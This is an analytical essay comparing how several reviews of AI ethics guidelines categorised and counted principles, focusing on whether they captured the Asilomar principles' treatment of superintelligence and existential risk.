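None of the eleven principles appears in every document. The first five each appear in more than half, and the study is known for this convergence. A slightly lower threshold would add beneficence, which falls two documents short. This is curious because Floridi and Cowls, in their five-principle framework, thought beneficence was perhaps the easiest of the four medical principles to observe. Prominent bodies with many kinds of members may be more inclined to write about the good of humanity than the average company or ministry.

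Jobin and colleagues emphasize the documents' disagreements as much as their agreement. The documents differ on what each principle means, why it matters, what and whom it applies to, and how to carry it out. On transparency, some issuers want developers to publish their source code, while others want them to disclose a system's limitations or how much money went into it. Data protection offices and non-profits tend to propose audits, and companies tend to propose technical fixes. On responsibility, the documents name developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry as accountable, and one suggests holding the AI itself accountable, much as a person would be.

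Some principles also conflict. A company that wants to remove bias from a system may need more data about more people, which is hard to reconcile with giving those people control over their data. Two organisations that both endorse fairness and privacy can therefore give a programmer opposite instructions.

### Ten passages that cite the Asilomar principles

In the journal version, the Asilomar principles are reference 70, cited in ten places, all in the paragraphs that describe the categories. The article does not specify which of the 23 principles it is citing, so the last column of this table is an inference from the wording.

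| Subject of the passage | Category | Probable Asilomar source |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency as a way to reduce harm and improve AI | Transparency | 7, Failure Transparency |
| Deliberate misuse through cyberwarfare and hacking | Non-maleficence | 2, Research Funding |
| Cooperation across disciplines and stakeholders | Non-maleficence | 3 to 5, on exchange and cooperation |
| Mitigation of risks where some damage may be unavoidable | Non-maleficence | 21, Risks |
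| Guarding against an "arms race" | Non-maleficence | 18, AI Arms Race |
| Privacy as a right | Privacy | 12, Personal Privacy |
| Privacy as data protection | Privacy | 12, Personal Privacy |
| Privacy linked to freedom | Privacy | 13, Liberty and Privacy |
| Economic prosperity | Beneficence | 15, Shared Prosperity |
| Benefit to "as many people as possible" | Beneficence | 14, Shared Benefit |

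Most of these citations are fair summaries, but the one on hacking is odd. The Future of Life Institute's list mentions hacking only in principle 2, where one of the questions for funded research is how to make future systems robust enough to do what we want "without malfunctioning or getting hacked". The article presents this as a warning about malicious use. Still, the citation suggests that the Zurich group coded the five research issues, which Floridi and Cowls had set aside. The citation on cooperation also suggests this, since its most likely sources, principles 3 to 5, are research issues too.

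The Asilomar list stands out most on privacy. Jobin and colleagues report that a few documents link privacy to freedom, citing only the Asilomar list and the statement of the European Group on Ethics. A reader who knew the principles only from this article might easily think they were mainly about digital rights and, to a lesser extent, weapons.

The passage on mitigation is the most important of the ten because it is probably where the study covers existential risk. The word "mitigation" occurs once in the Asilomar text, in principle 21, which names existential risks. The article's corresponding sentence describes documents that accept that some damage may be unavoidable and call for assessing, reducing and mitigating the risks. Beside the Asilomar principles, it cites, among others, a statement by radiologists' societies and a World Economic Forum paper on discrimination in machine learning.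 The sentence is true, since all of these issuers want to mitigate risks. But it is odd to accept extinction as possibly unavoidable damage, the way one could reasonably accept a scanner misreading one image in a thousand.

None of the ten passages mentions superintelligence, self-improving systems or existential risk. The phrase "existential risk" appears in the article only in the name of the Cambridge centre, which helped publish another of the documents. OpenAI's 2018 Charter is entirely about AGI, but the article similarly cites it only on other topics: industry standards, arms races, benefit to humanity, concentrated power and conflicts of interest.

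### What the citations leave out

The article also omits much of the ordinary material in the Asilomar list. It cites Dubai's principles and the IEEE's as examples of documents that call for aligning AI with human values, but not the Asilomar list, whose principle 10 is called "Value Alignment". It also leaves the list out of the six documents cited for a sentence about autonomy, although under principle 16 humans should choose whether to delegate decisions, and the category includes the code "choice".

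The article also omits Asilomar from other citations where its principles are relevant. Principle 6 begins by stating that AI systems "should be safe and secure", but the article cites four other documents for general calls for safety and security. Principle 8 calls for explanations that a competent human authority can audit, but the article cites the UNI Global Union and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence for explanations "auditable by humans". Principles 15 and 23 both refer to benefiting "all humanity" or "all of humanity", but the five documents cited for benefit to "humanity" do not include the Asilomar list.

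The Partnership on AI's first tenet and Asilomar principle 14 share the words "benefit and empower as many people as possible". Jobin and colleagues cite both documents for "as many people as possible", but of the two, they cite only the Partnership's for empowerment, which comes under freedom and autonomy. Since the wording is the same, it can't explain the difference in citation.

The references in the paragraphs look like examples, not full lists of the documents behind each count, so the coder did not necessarily miss all these things. The clearest case is dignity, where the table counts thirteen documents but the paragraph cites only eleven. The Asilomar list, whose principle 11 names "human dignity", may well be one of the other two.

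The preprint also shows that Jobin and colleagues coded at least one subject they did not discuss in the text. Its supplement lists "arms race" among the themes, but its text never mentions an arms race and cites the Asilomar principles only nine times. The tenth citation came in a sentence about an arms race that they added for the journal. They may likewise have tagged superintelligence or existential risk somewhere among the 3,457 codes without mentioning it in the article. The citations show what readers of the article learned about the Asilomar principles, and most readers learned nothing else about them from the study.

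### A theme for the arms race and none for superintelligence

The supplement shows an earlier stage of the analysis in a table of all the themes that remained after sorting, grouped by whether they answer "what?", "who?" or "how?". Besides the eleven ethical categories, the table includes themes for technical matters such as accuracy and data security, people such as designers and policy makers, and measures such as taxes and whistleblowing.

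The themes about AI's effects include a group headed "Risks", which covers risks in general, malfunction, misuse, deception, discrimination, surveillance, manipulation and arms race. Nothing in the table refers to superintelligence, AGI, self-improvement, loss of control or extinction. Principle 21 would fit under risks in general, and principle 22 perhaps under a theme called "Monitoring/Precaution". Principle 19, on not assuming an upper limit to AI's capabilities, might have gone under "Ambiguity & uncertainty", although that theme belongs to a group about methodological challenges.

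Leaving superintelligence out of the eleven categories is defensible because they are ethical principles, such as justice and dignity, and superintelligence is a kind of technology. But this does not explain why the list of risks omits uncontrollable machines, since it includes an arms race, which is not a value either.

Rarity does not fully explain it either. The journal article cites only three documents on arms races: Dubai's principles, OpenAI's Charter and the Asilomar list. Two of those also deal with AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The comparison is rough, because more documents may have mentioned an arms race than the article cites, as with dignity. Vocabulary may also have played a part. "Arms race" is a fixed phrase that a coder can recognise, whereas different documents use "superintelligence", "AGI" and "highly autonomous systems", and a coder has to decide that these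 terms belong together before they can become a theme.

The title of Asilomar Principle 17, "Non-subversion", appears in the published table as one of the codes merged into non-maleficence. The word is so unusual in this setting that it very likely came from the Asilomar text. Under the principle, those who control highly advanced AI should respect and improve "the social and civic processes on which the health of society depends". A company that used such a system to rig elections would violate it.

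The category is defensible, since subverting a society is a harm. But the article's paragraphs on non-maleficence describe harm mainly as discrimination, violation of privacy and bodily injury, with rarer kinds including lost skills and emotional damage. They do not mention the capture of civic institutions. The article places the OpenAI Charter's commitment to avoid concentrating power under beneficence, as a strategy for promoting good. Much the same concern from two documents is therefore split between categories, and no row in the table counts both together.

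### The same principles under different headings

The two studies also differ on where ordinary Asilomar principles belong. Floridi and Cowls put shared benefit and shared prosperity under justice, while Jobin and colleagues cite the Asilomar list for both under beneficence and never cite it under justice. Jobin and colleagues are more consistent here because they put the phrase shared by the Asilomar list and the Partnership on AI under the same heading in both cases.

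"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" could have cited the Asilomar principles under both beneficence and justice. Its justice category includes "access and distribution", and it cites the UNI Global Union's principles under beneficence for prosperity and again under justice for fair access to AI's benefits. A document can count towards several categories, so the Asilomar list may have been counted under justice without being cited there in the text.

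Privacy is a category of its own in the Zurich study, whereas the framework treats it as part of non-maleficence. The framework quotes only one Asilomar principle in full, principle 16 on human control, and uses it to support autonomy, while the Zurich study does not cite the list on autonomy. The categories "justice", "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" therefore cover different content in the two studies. Vayena had co-written the framework's 2018 version, which used the same five headings, so the differences suggest that sorting principles under such headings depends heavily on the sorter's judgment.

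### What counting documents can and cannot show

The counts are good evidence of how common a theme was. Transparency appears in 73 documents and solidarity in six, and no reasonable change to the coding would reverse that order. Smaller gaps are less reliable. If a second coder had classified a few documents differently for privacy (47) or beneficence (41), the study might have reported convergence on four or six principles instead of five.

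The number of documents that mention a theme doesn't show how much the theme matters. If ninety residents of a building complain about noise and one reports a smell of gas, a table of complaints puts the gas at the bottom, and someone still has to check whether either complaint is right. The case for attention to existential risk in principle 21 rests on expected impact, so a count of documents has no bearing on it.

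Jobin and colleagues point out that sustainability, dignity and solidarity are underrepresented and may be "flying under the radar" of the mainstream debate. They find the neglect of sustainability especially worrying because AI uses so much computing power and therefore energy. This argument rests on the importance of sustainability rather than on the counts. They could make it because their table included sustainability and showed a low count for it. The table had no row for existential risk, so no low count prompted a similar remark.

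The limitations they list mostly concern the search. Search engines tailor their results, the five languages probably tilted the sample towards English, and new documents kept appearing after April 2019. Ienca and Vayena, two of the three, soon returned to the subject in *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), written for the Council of Europe. The three also acknowledge that coding involves judgement, and offer the second reviewer and checks against the ethics literature as safeguards.

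Those safeguards limit the effect of one person's idiosyncrasies, but they help less with a subject that the ethics literature of the time seldom discussed, because two reviewers trained in the same field may agree to put it in the same familiar category. Publishing the coded passages would have helped more, since anyone could then have searched them for "superintelligence".

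## Later hand-coded reviews and their categories

Other teams soon repeated the Zurich group's exercise with more documents or different categories, usually building on earlier collections. For a report to the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena searched the list of 84 documents that they had compiled with Jobin. Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, checked their own collection against the same list. Because the samples overlap, agreement between two of these reviews is only partly independent evidence. The reviews differ much more in their categories, which affects how visible a subject like superintelligence is in their results.

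### Eight themes for 36 documents

Jessica Fjeld and four co-authors published *Principled Artificial Intelligence* in January 2020 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to Corrêa and colleagues' summary, it covers 36 prominent documents, 13 of them by governments and eight by companies. Fjeld's team kept the sample small so that readers could compare individual documents side by side on a chart. They left out texts that only described AI and texts about a single application, such as facial recognition. The Asilomar list is well known, makes recommendations and concerns AI in general, so it is very likely one of the 36.

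Fjeld's group sorted the contents into eight themes. Fairness and non-discrimination appears in every document, privacy and accountability in 97% each, transparency and explainability in 94%, safety and security in 81%, and professional responsibility in 78%. Human control of technology and the promotion of human values come last, at 69% each. These shares are higher than the Zurich group's, whose most common principle reached 87%, possibly because prominent documents resemble one another more than obscure ones do. Broad themes such as the promotion of human values also raise the shares, since most writing on AI ethics is likely to touch on them.

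None of the eight theme titles refers to AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. However, each theme groups several narrower principles, and professional responsibility includes one on considering long-term effects. That principle is not specific to superintelligence, since a developer can follow it by considering either unemployment in thirty years or extinction.

One of the narrower principles under "promotion of human values" is about using AI to benefit society. Judging by its title, Asilomar principle 23, "Common Good", would fit there, but so would any company's promise to make useful products. The five-principle framework has the same problem with this title.

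A shared theme can also hide flat disagreement. Corrêa and colleagues give an example from Fjeld's discussion of privacy, using two documents that both count towards the 97%. A Chinese white paper from 2018 mentions that AI can obtain more information about people than they have consented to give. An Indian discussion paper from the same year calls for the population to become aware enough to consent properly.

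### The Zurich categories with 116 documents

Ienca and Vayena wrote their 2020 report for a committee of the Council of Europe, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights. They searched four existing collections, including Fjeld's and their own earlier one, then the websites of 45 leading AI companies from a magazine's ranking, and then the wider web. By February 2020 they had 116 documents: 39 from government agencies, 36 from companies, 28 from academic and research institutions and 13 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

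The Asilomar list was in one of the collections they searched, so they must have considered it. Their criteria excluded intergovernmental bodies, conference summaries and documents aimed only at actors outside the private sector. The Asilomar principles came out of a conference but do not summarise it, and several plainly apply to companies, so the list probably met their criteria.

The two authors did not develop new categories. They sorted what they found into the eleven from 2019 and reported that everything fitted. The results barely moved:

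- Transparency stayed at 87% of documents, and justice and fairness rose from 81% to 84%.
- Non-maleficence went from 71% to 72%, and responsibility fell from 71% to 68%.
- Privacy made the largest move, from 56% to 64%.
- Beneficence, which had fallen one document short of half the sample in 2019, now appeared in exactly half (58 of 116).

The report has no category for AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, and no measure of time horizon. Its text does not discuss those subjects either. The closest passage, under solidarity, is about AI's long-term effects on jobs.

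As part of their analysis, Ienca and Vayena looked for principles that were rare or missing, so that the Council of Europe would not carry the gaps in voluntary guidelines into binding law. They found sustainability, dignity and solidarity, the same three as in 2019. Existential risk again had no category of its own, so they could not have noticed a low count for it.

For a comparison between regions, they added an automated search. They turned the codes behind each category into text patterns, translated them into the languages of the sample, and counted a theme as present if a document contained at least one match. If the printed codes were applied to the longer-term Asilomar principles, "Recursive Self-Improvement" would match non-maleficence because it contains "safety", and "Common Good" would match beneficence by its title alone. "Capability Caution" would match nothing. "Risks" would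 also match nothing, because the codes for non-maleficence include "harm", "precaution" and "prevention" but not "risk", "catastrophic" or "existential". "Importance" would match sustainability because it contains "resources", a code meant for energy, although the principle refers to money and effort.

### AGI and existential threats as a topic

Schiff and colleagues published papers from a single project in 2020 and 2021. The 2020 paper is a progress report on 88 English-language documents, 50 from the public sector, 20 from companies and 18 from NGOs. They had not finished coding, so they gave no figures for any topic. This paper is also the clearest about Asilomar. They list the principles with the Montreal Declaration as NGO documents that came out of international workshops and collaboration. They remark that NGO documents are among the most participatory, but that their writers are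 often outside the companies and governments they hope to change. In the first paragraph, they mention "existential threats from 'superintelligence'" as a possible risk of AI.

The 2021 article covers 112 documents from 25 countries, selected from 224 candidates: 54 from the public sector, 26 from the private sector and 32 from NGOs. Each document had to be published between January 2016 and July 2019, be available in English, and deal with both AI and ethics in general. The Asilomar list meets these conditions and was already in the collection a year earlier, so it is almost certainly among the 112.

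Schiff and colleagues thought earlier scholars had looked too hard for agreement, so they used 25 narrower topics. For example, they treated misinformation and psychological harm as separate topics instead of two kinds of harm. They developed the list by reading a few documents, drawing on their own knowledge and testing it on more documents. One of the 25 topics is "artificial general intelligence (AGI) and existential threats".

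They also replaced the usual yes or no with a score. A document gets 0 if a topic is absent, 1 if it is mentioned in passing, and 2 if it has its own principle or section or is otherwise developed. Length doesn't matter, so a single clear sentence in a one-page code can get a 2. The same person coded all 112 documents first, and the team spent more than 40 hours settling differences between coders. They assigned a passage to a topic only if it contained the relevant keywords or was unmistakably about that topic.

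Under these rules, the Asilomar list should get the top score for AGI and existential threats, because it has separate principles that mention existential risks (principle 21) and superintelligence (principle 23). Principle 19 might not have qualified, since it refers only to "upper limits on future AI capabilities", but one clear principle is enough. A document with one sentence about existential risk can therefore score as high as a list with five principles on advanced AI.

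The six topics with the least coverage were AGI and existential threats, cultural sensitivity, psychological impacts, misinformation, relationships between people, and relationships between people and robots. The coders looked for AGI and existential threats in every text, so the low coverage is good evidence that the topic was rare in the documents of 2016 to 2019.

The ranking uses average scores, so a topic that a few organisations discuss fully can score the same as one that more organisations mention only in passing. If ten of the 112 documents discussed a topic fully, at two points each, and the rest did not mention it, the average would be 20 divided by 112, or about 0.18. Twenty documents with a passing mention, at one point each, would produce the same average.

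A score also measures attention, not agreement. Schiff and colleagues report that most of the documents that discussed AGI or existential threats called them uncertain or unrealistic, and so not a current priority. Their examples are a 2016 report from the US president's office and a 2018 report from Austria's robotics council. A document that spends a whole section arguing against worry about superintelligence can receive the same score of 2 as the Asilomar list. Support for the longer-term principles was therefore even rarer than their low ranking implies. Schiff and colleagues add that people who care about long-term safety may find this "explicit deprioritization" a serious concern.

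### Short-term and long-term concerns in 200 documents

Corrêa and colleagues made several criticisms of earlier reviews, mainly that their samples were too small. Among the gaps in the documents that prompted their own study, they cite Hagendorff's observation that long-term risks such as AGI safety received little discussion. Their sample contains 200 documents from 37 countries. It very likely includes the Asilomar list, because one of the two collections they started from grew out of the keyword study by Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, which had the list among its original 27 sets.

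Ten researchers divided the documents among themselves for a first reading, and one member of the team then went through all 200 so that every text met the same judge. They ended up with 17 principles, which in their view cover all the "values and worries" they could find. None is about AGI, superintelligence or existential risk, but three have room for them:

- "Reliability/Safety/Security/Trustworthiness" (78% of documents) is the obvious place for strict controls on self-improving systems, as well as for software that doesn't crash.
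- "Human-Centeredness/Alignment" includes the demand that AI should match human values. The researchers call it a catch-all. One of their examples is IBM's advice to design AI for the norms and values of "your user group", which is some distance from Asilomar principle 10 and its "highly autonomous" systems.
- "Sustainability" means counting the well-being of future generations. Taken literally, this is a reason to prevent extinction, since without people there are no future generations, but the examples are environmental costs and the protection of non-human life.

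In addition to the principles, the team coded each document's "impact scope", meaning the dangers that had led its authors to write it. Every document went into exactly one of three classes:

| Class | Examples of concerns | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term | discrimination, opaque algorithms, privacy, legal accountability | 47% |
| Both | interference in democracy, autonomous weapons, existential risks, environment, lost jobs, education | 52% |
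| Long-term | sentient AI, misaligned AGI, superintelligent AI, existential risks | 2% |

The team's discussion gives the last figure as 1.5%, or three of 200 documents, and describes this as seemingly low attention to AI's long-term impacts. But the figure counts only documents that focus mainly on future systems and do not give today's problems comparable weight. The Asilomar list includes principles on privacy and judicial decisions, so by the team's definitions it belongs under "both". The 1.5% is therefore not the share of documents that address superintelligence, because it leaves out the best-known guideline set that does.

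The 52% is no better as an estimate, because the mixed class also contains documents about retraining workers or saving energy, whose writers may never have considered extinction. From these figures alone, the number of documents that mention existential risk could be anywhere from a handful to more than a hundred. Schiff and colleagues' narrower topic comes from an older and smaller sample, but it gives a much better estimate, near the bottom of that range.

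The mixed class, for documents that discuss both present and future issues, would have been more useful if the team had separated its contents. Existential risk appears in the definitions of two classes, while autonomous weapons and lost jobs appear in only one. The distinction between a "long-term" document and a mixed one therefore depends on whether the authors also discuss the present, not on how seriously they take the future.

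The researchers published their database, with a paraphrase of every principle in every document, and an online tool for filtering it. They suggest that users explore questions such as which institutions care more about the long term. Schiff's group also released its document-level data. Anyone who distrusts the categories can therefore re-sort at least some of the material, which was much harder with the 2019 study.

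### What the larger samples changed

| Study | Documents | Categories | Asilomar in the sample | Place for AGI, superintelligence, existential risk or time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 | 8 themes | Very likely | A narrower principle on long-term effects |
| Schiff and colleagues, 2020 | 88 | About 25 topics | Yes, by name | No figures yet |
| Ienca and Vayena, 2020 | 116 | 11 principles | Probably | None |
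| Schiff and colleagues, 2021 | 112 | 25 topics | Almost certainly | One topic, among the six least covered |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2024 | 200 | 17 principles | Very likely | No principle, but a code for short-term and long-term concerns |

Whether a review showed long-term risk depended on its categories and had little to do with how many documents it covered. Ienca and Vayena read 116 documents and Schiff's group read 112 at about the same time, but only Schiff's group reported a clear figure for existential risk. Ienca and Vayena would still have had no such figure if they had sorted another thousand documents under the same eleven headings.

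Reviewing more documents did not change the list of popular principles. Transparency, fairness and privacy are near the top in every review. Schiff and colleagues put social responsibility first, while the similar topic of beneficence was only sixth in the Zurich study. This difference probably reflects how broadly each team defined its categories more than it reflects the documents. Corrêa's group found roughly the same leading principles, with reliability and safety added.

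Larger samples made complete agreement look less likely. Fairness appeared in all 36 of Fjeld's documents, but no principle appeared in all 116 of Ienca and Vayena's. The larger samples also covered a few more countries. Ienca and Vayena included documents from Russia and Mexico, which had been absent in 2019, but still had none from an individual African or South American country. South America, Africa and Oceania together make up less than 4.5% of Corrêa's sample, and China makes up 5.5%, even though it published more AI research than the United States in 2019. Corrêa and colleagues do not attribute these gaps to a lack of interest. They cite a lively African literature on AI ethics in academic papers, which their search was not designed to find.

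A less obvious limit is the age of the documents reviewed. Schiff's group covered documents up to July 2019, and Ienca and Vayena up to February 2020. Corrêa's review is later, but 129 of its 200 documents appeared between 2017 and 2019, 61 of them in 2018 alone, so even the largest sample consists mostly of documents from the wave that the Asilomar list helped to start. Its low figure for long-term concerns describes what organisations wrote when AGI seemed remote to most of them, not what guidelines have said since ChatGPT.

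### Companies, governments and non-profits

Schiff and colleagues designed their 2021 study to compare sectors. Public-sector documents covered 16.6 of the 25 topics on average, NGO documents 15.5, and company documents 12. Company documents were also much shorter, averaging 14 pages against 46 for NGOs and 39 for the public sector, which may partly explain why they covered fewer topics. Governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth. NGOs wrote more than companies about accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI, while companies favoured problems with an apparent technical fix, such as biased algorithms.

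Schiff and colleagues plotted the average score for each topic by sector, but they do not mention AGI and existential threats among the notable differences, although NGOs might be expected to be well ahead on this topic too because they include groups like the Future of Life Institute. The topic's overall average is so low that there is little room for a large gap between sectors. It is also risky to guess what a document covers from the type of organisation that produced it. According to Corrêa and colleagues, 88% of the companies' documents in Fjeld's sample refer to human rights, compared with 46% of the governments'.

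Corrêa's team breaks down each of its three classes of impact by type of institution. For long-term concerns, it reports 66% for academic institutions and 33% for non-profits. These must be shares of the only three documents in the study with a long-term focus, two from academic institutions and one from a non-profit. They can't be shares of all the documents each type of institution produced, because academic institutions produced 25 (12.5% of the sample), and two thirds of that is about 17. With only three documents, moving one to another class would change the percentages substantially, so they can't support a general claim that academics or non-profits care more about long-term risk.

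The figures for companies and governments are based on more documents. Each of the two sectors produced about 24% of the sample, or 48 documents. Companies produced 33% of the roughly 94 short-term documents, or 31, so about two thirds of their documents cover only present problems. Governments produced 28% of the roughly 103 mixed documents, or 29, so about 60% of their documents also cover longer-term problems. No more than about a third of the companies' documents can do so.

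By this measure, governments paid more attention to the long term than companies did. But the mixed class includes job losses and education reform, and Schiff and colleagues found that governments wrote about unemployment more than any other group did. These topics could account for the governments' entire lead, even if their documents never mentioned superintelligence.

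## Two studies that looked for AGI and existential risk and disagreed

Two comparisons older than most of these reviews had already checked whether guidelines discussed very advanced AI. In 2018, Zeng and colleagues reported that most of their 27 documents did not cover AGI or superintelligence. In the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Thilo Hagendorff wrote that none of his 21 guidelines discussed existential threats. At least eight documents, including the Asilomar principles and OpenAI's Charter, are in both samples, so the choice of documents does not explain the difference.

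### Ten topics and a computer search

Zeng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences took 13 of their documents from academic and non-profit bodies, ten from industry and four from governments. They extracted the titles of the principles and enough of the explanations to make the titles clear, then chose keywords by hand for ten topics. Nine are familiar, such as privacy, fairness and safety. The tenth, "AGI/ASI" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), has only three keywords: "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".

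A search for the exact word "fairness" can miss a code that calls for "fair" treatment. To find such variants, the team used word2vec, which represents each word as a list of numbers called a word vector. A program works through a large body of text, in this case news articles, and adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar surroundings have similar vectors.

Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are. It treats each list as an arrow and compares the directions in which the arrows point:

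similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top half means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The bottom half is the length of one arrow times the length of the other. Real word vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose "fairness" is (4, 3), "unfair" is (3, 4) and "tractor" is (−3, 4), so each arrow has length 5. The similarity of "fairness" and "unfair" is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. For "fairness" and "tractor" it is (−12 + 12) / 25, or 0.

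Opposites often come out as similar because people use them in the same contexts, and the team's expanded list for "fairness" includes "unfair" and "unfairness". This helps in a search for topics, since a document that forbids unfair decisions is about fairness. But it also means the search, like the scores from Schiff's group, measures attention to a topic rather than agreement.

For each keyword, the computer ranked other words by similarity, and a person read down the list to the first word with an obviously different meaning and discarded everything below it. This rule kept irrelevant words out, but a single stray word could end a list early. If the ranking for "privacy" ran "confidentiality", "anonymity", "convenience", "secrecy", the person would stop at "convenience" and lose "secrecy", which is a good match. "AGI" was especially at risk because in American news it also stands for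 adjusted gross income, a figure on tax returns, so the words ranked closest to it may well have been tax terms.

A document covers a topic if any word on the topic's list appears in it even once. The document's topic coverage is the percentage of the ten topics it covers. Suppose a company's entire code is "AI must be safe and fair, and must protect privacy." Of the hand-picked keywords, only "privacy" appears in the code, so its coverage is 10%. The widened lists include "fair" and presumably "safe", which raises the coverage to 30%.

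### The Asilomar list under the keyword search

The same method can be applied by hand to the text of the principles on the Future of Life Institute's page:

| Topic | Matching words in the Asilomar list | Found by the hand-picked keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | humanity, beneficial, dignity, common good | Yes |
| Collaboration | cooperation | Yes |
| Share | shared | Only as a variant of "share" |
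| Fairness | fair | Only as a variant of "fairness" |
| Transparency | transparency | Yes |
| Privacy | privacy | Yes |
| Security | secure, hacked | Only as variants of "security" and "hacks" |
| Safety | safety | Yes |
| Accountability | responsibility | Yes |
| AGI/ASI | superintelligence | Yes |

The Asilomar list therefore covers seven topics with the original keywords and probably all ten with the widened lists. Fairness is the most doubtful, because the word "fair" appears only once, in a question under principle 2 about making legal systems, not AI, "more fair and efficient". Zeng and colleagues may have left that question out of the text they extracted, in which case the Asilomar list would cover nine topics.

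Either score would put the Asilomar list among the top six documents in their ranking. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, published in 2018, covered eight topics and shared seventh place, so six documents must have covered nine or ten.

The hand count also helps explain a puzzling sentence in the article, "one of the principle proposals covered all the major topics". The sentence makes sense as printed, since the Asilomar list seems able to cover all ten topics. "One" could be a misprint for "none", because according to the abstract no set of principles is complete, but a document can mention all ten topics and still be incomplete.

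The Asilomar list is marked as covering AGI/ASI because of a single word in principle 23. Without it, the keyword search would have found nothing on the topic. Principle 21 names existential risks and principle 22 requires controls on self-improving systems, but the keywords do not include "existential", "catastrophic" or "self-improvement".

Other documents in the sample discuss future AI in statements that contain none of the three keywords. IBM's principles from 2017 state that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", the kind of assumption that principle 19 advises against. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence requires AI itself to follow the society's guidelines if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". The search therefore probably missed some documents that discuss very advanced AI. Its main finding is still credible,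 because Schiff's group later looked for the subject by hand and also found it rare.

Keywords can also become less useful as the meanings of words change. "Super intelligence" would now be a poor search term for US government documents, since a September 2026 executive order directed federal agencies to use the term for all AI.

Zeng and colleagues saw the lack of attention to AGI and superintelligence as a gap that future guidelines should fill. They recommended long-term planning for both so that people could prepare for the risks. Zeng later led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which encourage research on those risks.

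They also compared the three kinds of publisher. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote more about security and less about accountability. The team did not report a difference for AGI. These results are weak because only four of the documents came from governments. Comparing three kinds of publisher on ten topics also allows 30 comparisons, and one or two would probably pass the usual test of significance by chance.

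### What the team noticed by reading

Zeng and colleagues supplemented their computer analysis by distinguishing two purposes of "transparency". One is fairness, as when a defendant asks why a program recommended refusing bail, even if the program worked as designed. The other is safety, as when an engineer asks why a self-driving car hit a wall. The team credited the Asilomar list with explicitly separating these purposes as "Judicial Transparency" and "Failure Transparency", whereas other documents usually covered only one or mixed them up.

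Their point about the danger of self-improving AI also came from the Asilomar list, though their search could not have found it under AGI/ASI. So they understood the longer-term principles better than their scores suggest.

The team put its collection on a public website, also called Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles. Zeng and colleagues explain that visitors can compare documents by keyword, topic or paragraph. The paragraph search lists principles with similar meanings, so someone could start from principle 22 and look for similar principles in other documents. This works much better for a rare subject than ten fixed topics do, if the visitor already knows what to look for.

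### Hagendorff's table and the missing row

For *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff read the guidelines himself and recorded in a table which of 22 issues each one covered. He chose documents he judged relevant to the international debate and left out most national and corporate ones. He also excluded a book on codes of ethics by Paula Boddington because it "merely repeats the Asilomar principles", so he evidently knew the list well.

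His table describes the Asilomar list as a "large collection of different principles", 646 words long and covering 12 issues. Only three of the 21 documents are shorter. The Obama administration's 2016 report on AI also covers 12 issues but is 22,787 words long.

Ten of the 12 issues are privacy, accountability, fairness, transparency, safety, the common good, human oversight, explainability, military use and human autonomy. The other two are almost certainly research funding and the issue labelled "science-policy link" in the table.

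"Science-Policy Link" is also the exact title of Asilomar principle 3. "Research Funding" is the title of principle 2, and "AI Arms Race", part of the table's row on military use, is the title of principle 18. Hagendorff probably took some of his headings from the Asilomar list. But only two of the five longer-term principles, "Risks" and "Common Good", have titles that appear in the headings. "Risks" appears in a row on public awareness and education, and "common good" shares a row with sustainability and well-being, so a mark in either row doesn't show whether a guideline discusses extinction or superintelligence.

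He wrote under the heading "Omissions" that none of the guidelines in his sample discussed existential threats or the danger of a malevolent AGI, and he called this the most striking gap.

### Testing the statement against the principles

The claim conflicts with Hagendorff's rule for filling in the table. He normally counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in at least one paragraph, rather than in isolated mentions. But he made an exception for guidelines so short that they contained only brief mentions. The Asilomar list qualifies, since its 23 principles average 28 words each.

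| Asilomar principle | Length without title | Treatment in Hagendorff's table |
|---|---|---|
| 18 AI Arms Race | 10 words | Marked, under military use |
| 3 Science-Policy Link | 12 words | Almost certainly marked, under the same name |
| 7 Failure Transparency | 13 words | Marked, under transparency, along with principle 8 |
| 21 Risks | 23 words | No row for existential risk |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | 29 words | No row for self-improving systems |
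| 23 Common Good | 26 words | No row for superintelligence |

Hagendorff marked the Asilomar list as covering the arms race on the basis of one ten-word sentence. Principle 21 is more than twice as long, names existential risks and calls for efforts to plan for and reduce them. By the standard he applied to the rest of the list, this counts as discussing existential threats, so his statement is wrong.

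A more charitable reading of Hagendorff is that the list names existential risk without discussing it. Principle 21 does not explain how AI could cause human extinction or how likely that is. Hagendorff is also right that the list never discusses a malevolent AGI. It does not use the term "AGI", and the systems in principle 22 are dangerous because they improve or copy themselves quickly, whatever their intentions.

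The statement could be defended on the charitable reading that a one-sentence demand does not count as discussion. But by that standard, nearly all the other marks in the Asilomar column should be removed too. Principle 18 does not explain how an arms race might begin, and principle 3 does not describe what researchers and policy-makers should talk about.

It also does not hold for other documents in the sample. The OpenAI Charter is about AGI throughout, and the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* name AGI and superintelligence. According to Schiff's group, a 2016 report from the US president's office raised the worry and set it aside. This is probably the 2016 report in Hagendorff's table. The statement is therefore doubtful for as many as four of the 21 documents.

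The mistake likely happened because Hagendorff's table has no row for existential risk. With one, he would have had to check each of the 21 documents for the topic, and he could hardly have left the Charter's cell blank. A keyword search has the advantage of checking every document for "superintelligence", including those where a human reader does not expect to find it.

### The 2020 journal version

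The journal version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* appeared in *Minds and Machines* in February 2020. It added a newer AI Now Institute report as a 22nd guideline and kept the figures it gave for the Asilomar list's length and number of issues. But Hagendorff rewrote the passage on omissions and removed the sentence about existential threats.

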